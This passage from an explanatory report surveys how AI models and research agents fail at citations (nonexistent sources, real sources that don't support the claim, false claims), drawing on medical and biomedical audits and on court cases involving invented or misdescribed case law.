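On Vals AI's separate score for sources, which is more informative here, the legal tools beat ChatGPT by 6 points on average, but ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest information. Vals AI points out that ChatGPT searches the web by default, while legal tools often search only their own databases. Limiting searches to a closed database excludes unreliable web pages but can also exclude corrections.

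### Medical citations and research agents

Medical audits also find that a real source may not support the claim it is cited for. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, cites SourceCheckup, an evaluation that tested whether the cited sources supported the medical statements in models' answers. Answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model had searched for sources. The article adds that a source must also be adequate for the decision at hand. A study can support a statement about a drug but still be unfit to guide treatment because it is too old or covers the wrong patients.

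*OpenBioRQ* (2026) measured the first two failures separately for agents that research open biomedical questions. Of 4,863 citations, only about 35 had invented identifiers. GLM-5.1 did much worse than the other models, inventing 15.3% of its identifiers, mostly clinical trial registration numbers that it supplied from memory. Of the citations that did exist, 15.9% did not support the claim. A program that checked only for existence would therefore catch the roughly 35 invented citations and miss about 770 that did not support their claims.

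General research agents more often cite sources that don't exist. This table separates the three kinds of failure, using the biomedical audit and the audits by Rao and colleagues and by Onweller and colleagues.

| Audit | Source does not exist | Source does not support the claim | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, ten models and agents | 3–13% of web addresses | not measured | not measured |
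| Onweller and colleagues, frontier models | under 6% of links failed | 23–61% of citations | not measured |
| *OpenBioRQ*, biomedical agents | 0.7% of citations | 15.9% of real citations | no answer key, since the questions are unsolved |

Estimates of how often cited pages support the claims vary widely. Rao and colleagues cite another test, in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's research agent and 94% of those by Claude with search. They point out that such rates apply only to pages that can be opened. If 10% of a system's links don't open and 80% of the rest support their claims, only 72% of all its citations lead to a page that supports the claim.

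Truth is the least measured of the three. The DRACO benchmark, which scores it separately, uses 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search company Perplexity. Rao and colleagues report that the best system's two weakest areas were citation quality (65%) and factual accuracy (68%). Graders need an expert's answer to score truth, but a program can test existence by looking up the source, so very large audits of existence are possible. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented by language models. No one has read papers on that scale to check whether the real references support the text.

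### Court filings

Court cases show the practical effect of these differences, because an opposing lawyer has a reason to read the sources. In *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023), two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* records ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law in the case.

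Lawyers can now catch the first kind of error for free. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a service from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it cannot find. The service does not test whether a case supports the point it is cited for. Hicks recommends reading the case carefully to check that, and using a citator to check whether the case has been overruled.

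The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) dealt with misused cases in *An v. Archblock*. A motion cited *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks* for the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery." *Deutsch* is a real case, but it concerns a request for an arrest warrant and does not contain the sentence. A search for the quotation would reveal this error, which a lookup of the case alone would miss.

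In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the same court dealt with an error that both checks would miss. A lawyer had used an AI tool to revise a brief, and filed a corrected version the day after the other side reported invented quotations. According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will's ruling of July 2026, the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for a statement about the financial interests of fiduciaries, an idea that does not appear in that decision. Without quotation marks, a program would have no exact wording to look for.

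*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a law firm whose policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. More than 200 employees had completed the firm's training. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal and did not verify the cases himself. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm. Human review is another stage with its own error rate, and it fails when each person relies on someone else to have read the source.

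Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 to 435 and then 376 over the first three quarters of the year, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, and does not consider the total large. But the database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The count probably misses more citations that misdescribe a real case than citations to a nonexistent case, because anyone can check in a minute whether a case exists, but finding a misdescription requires reading the case.
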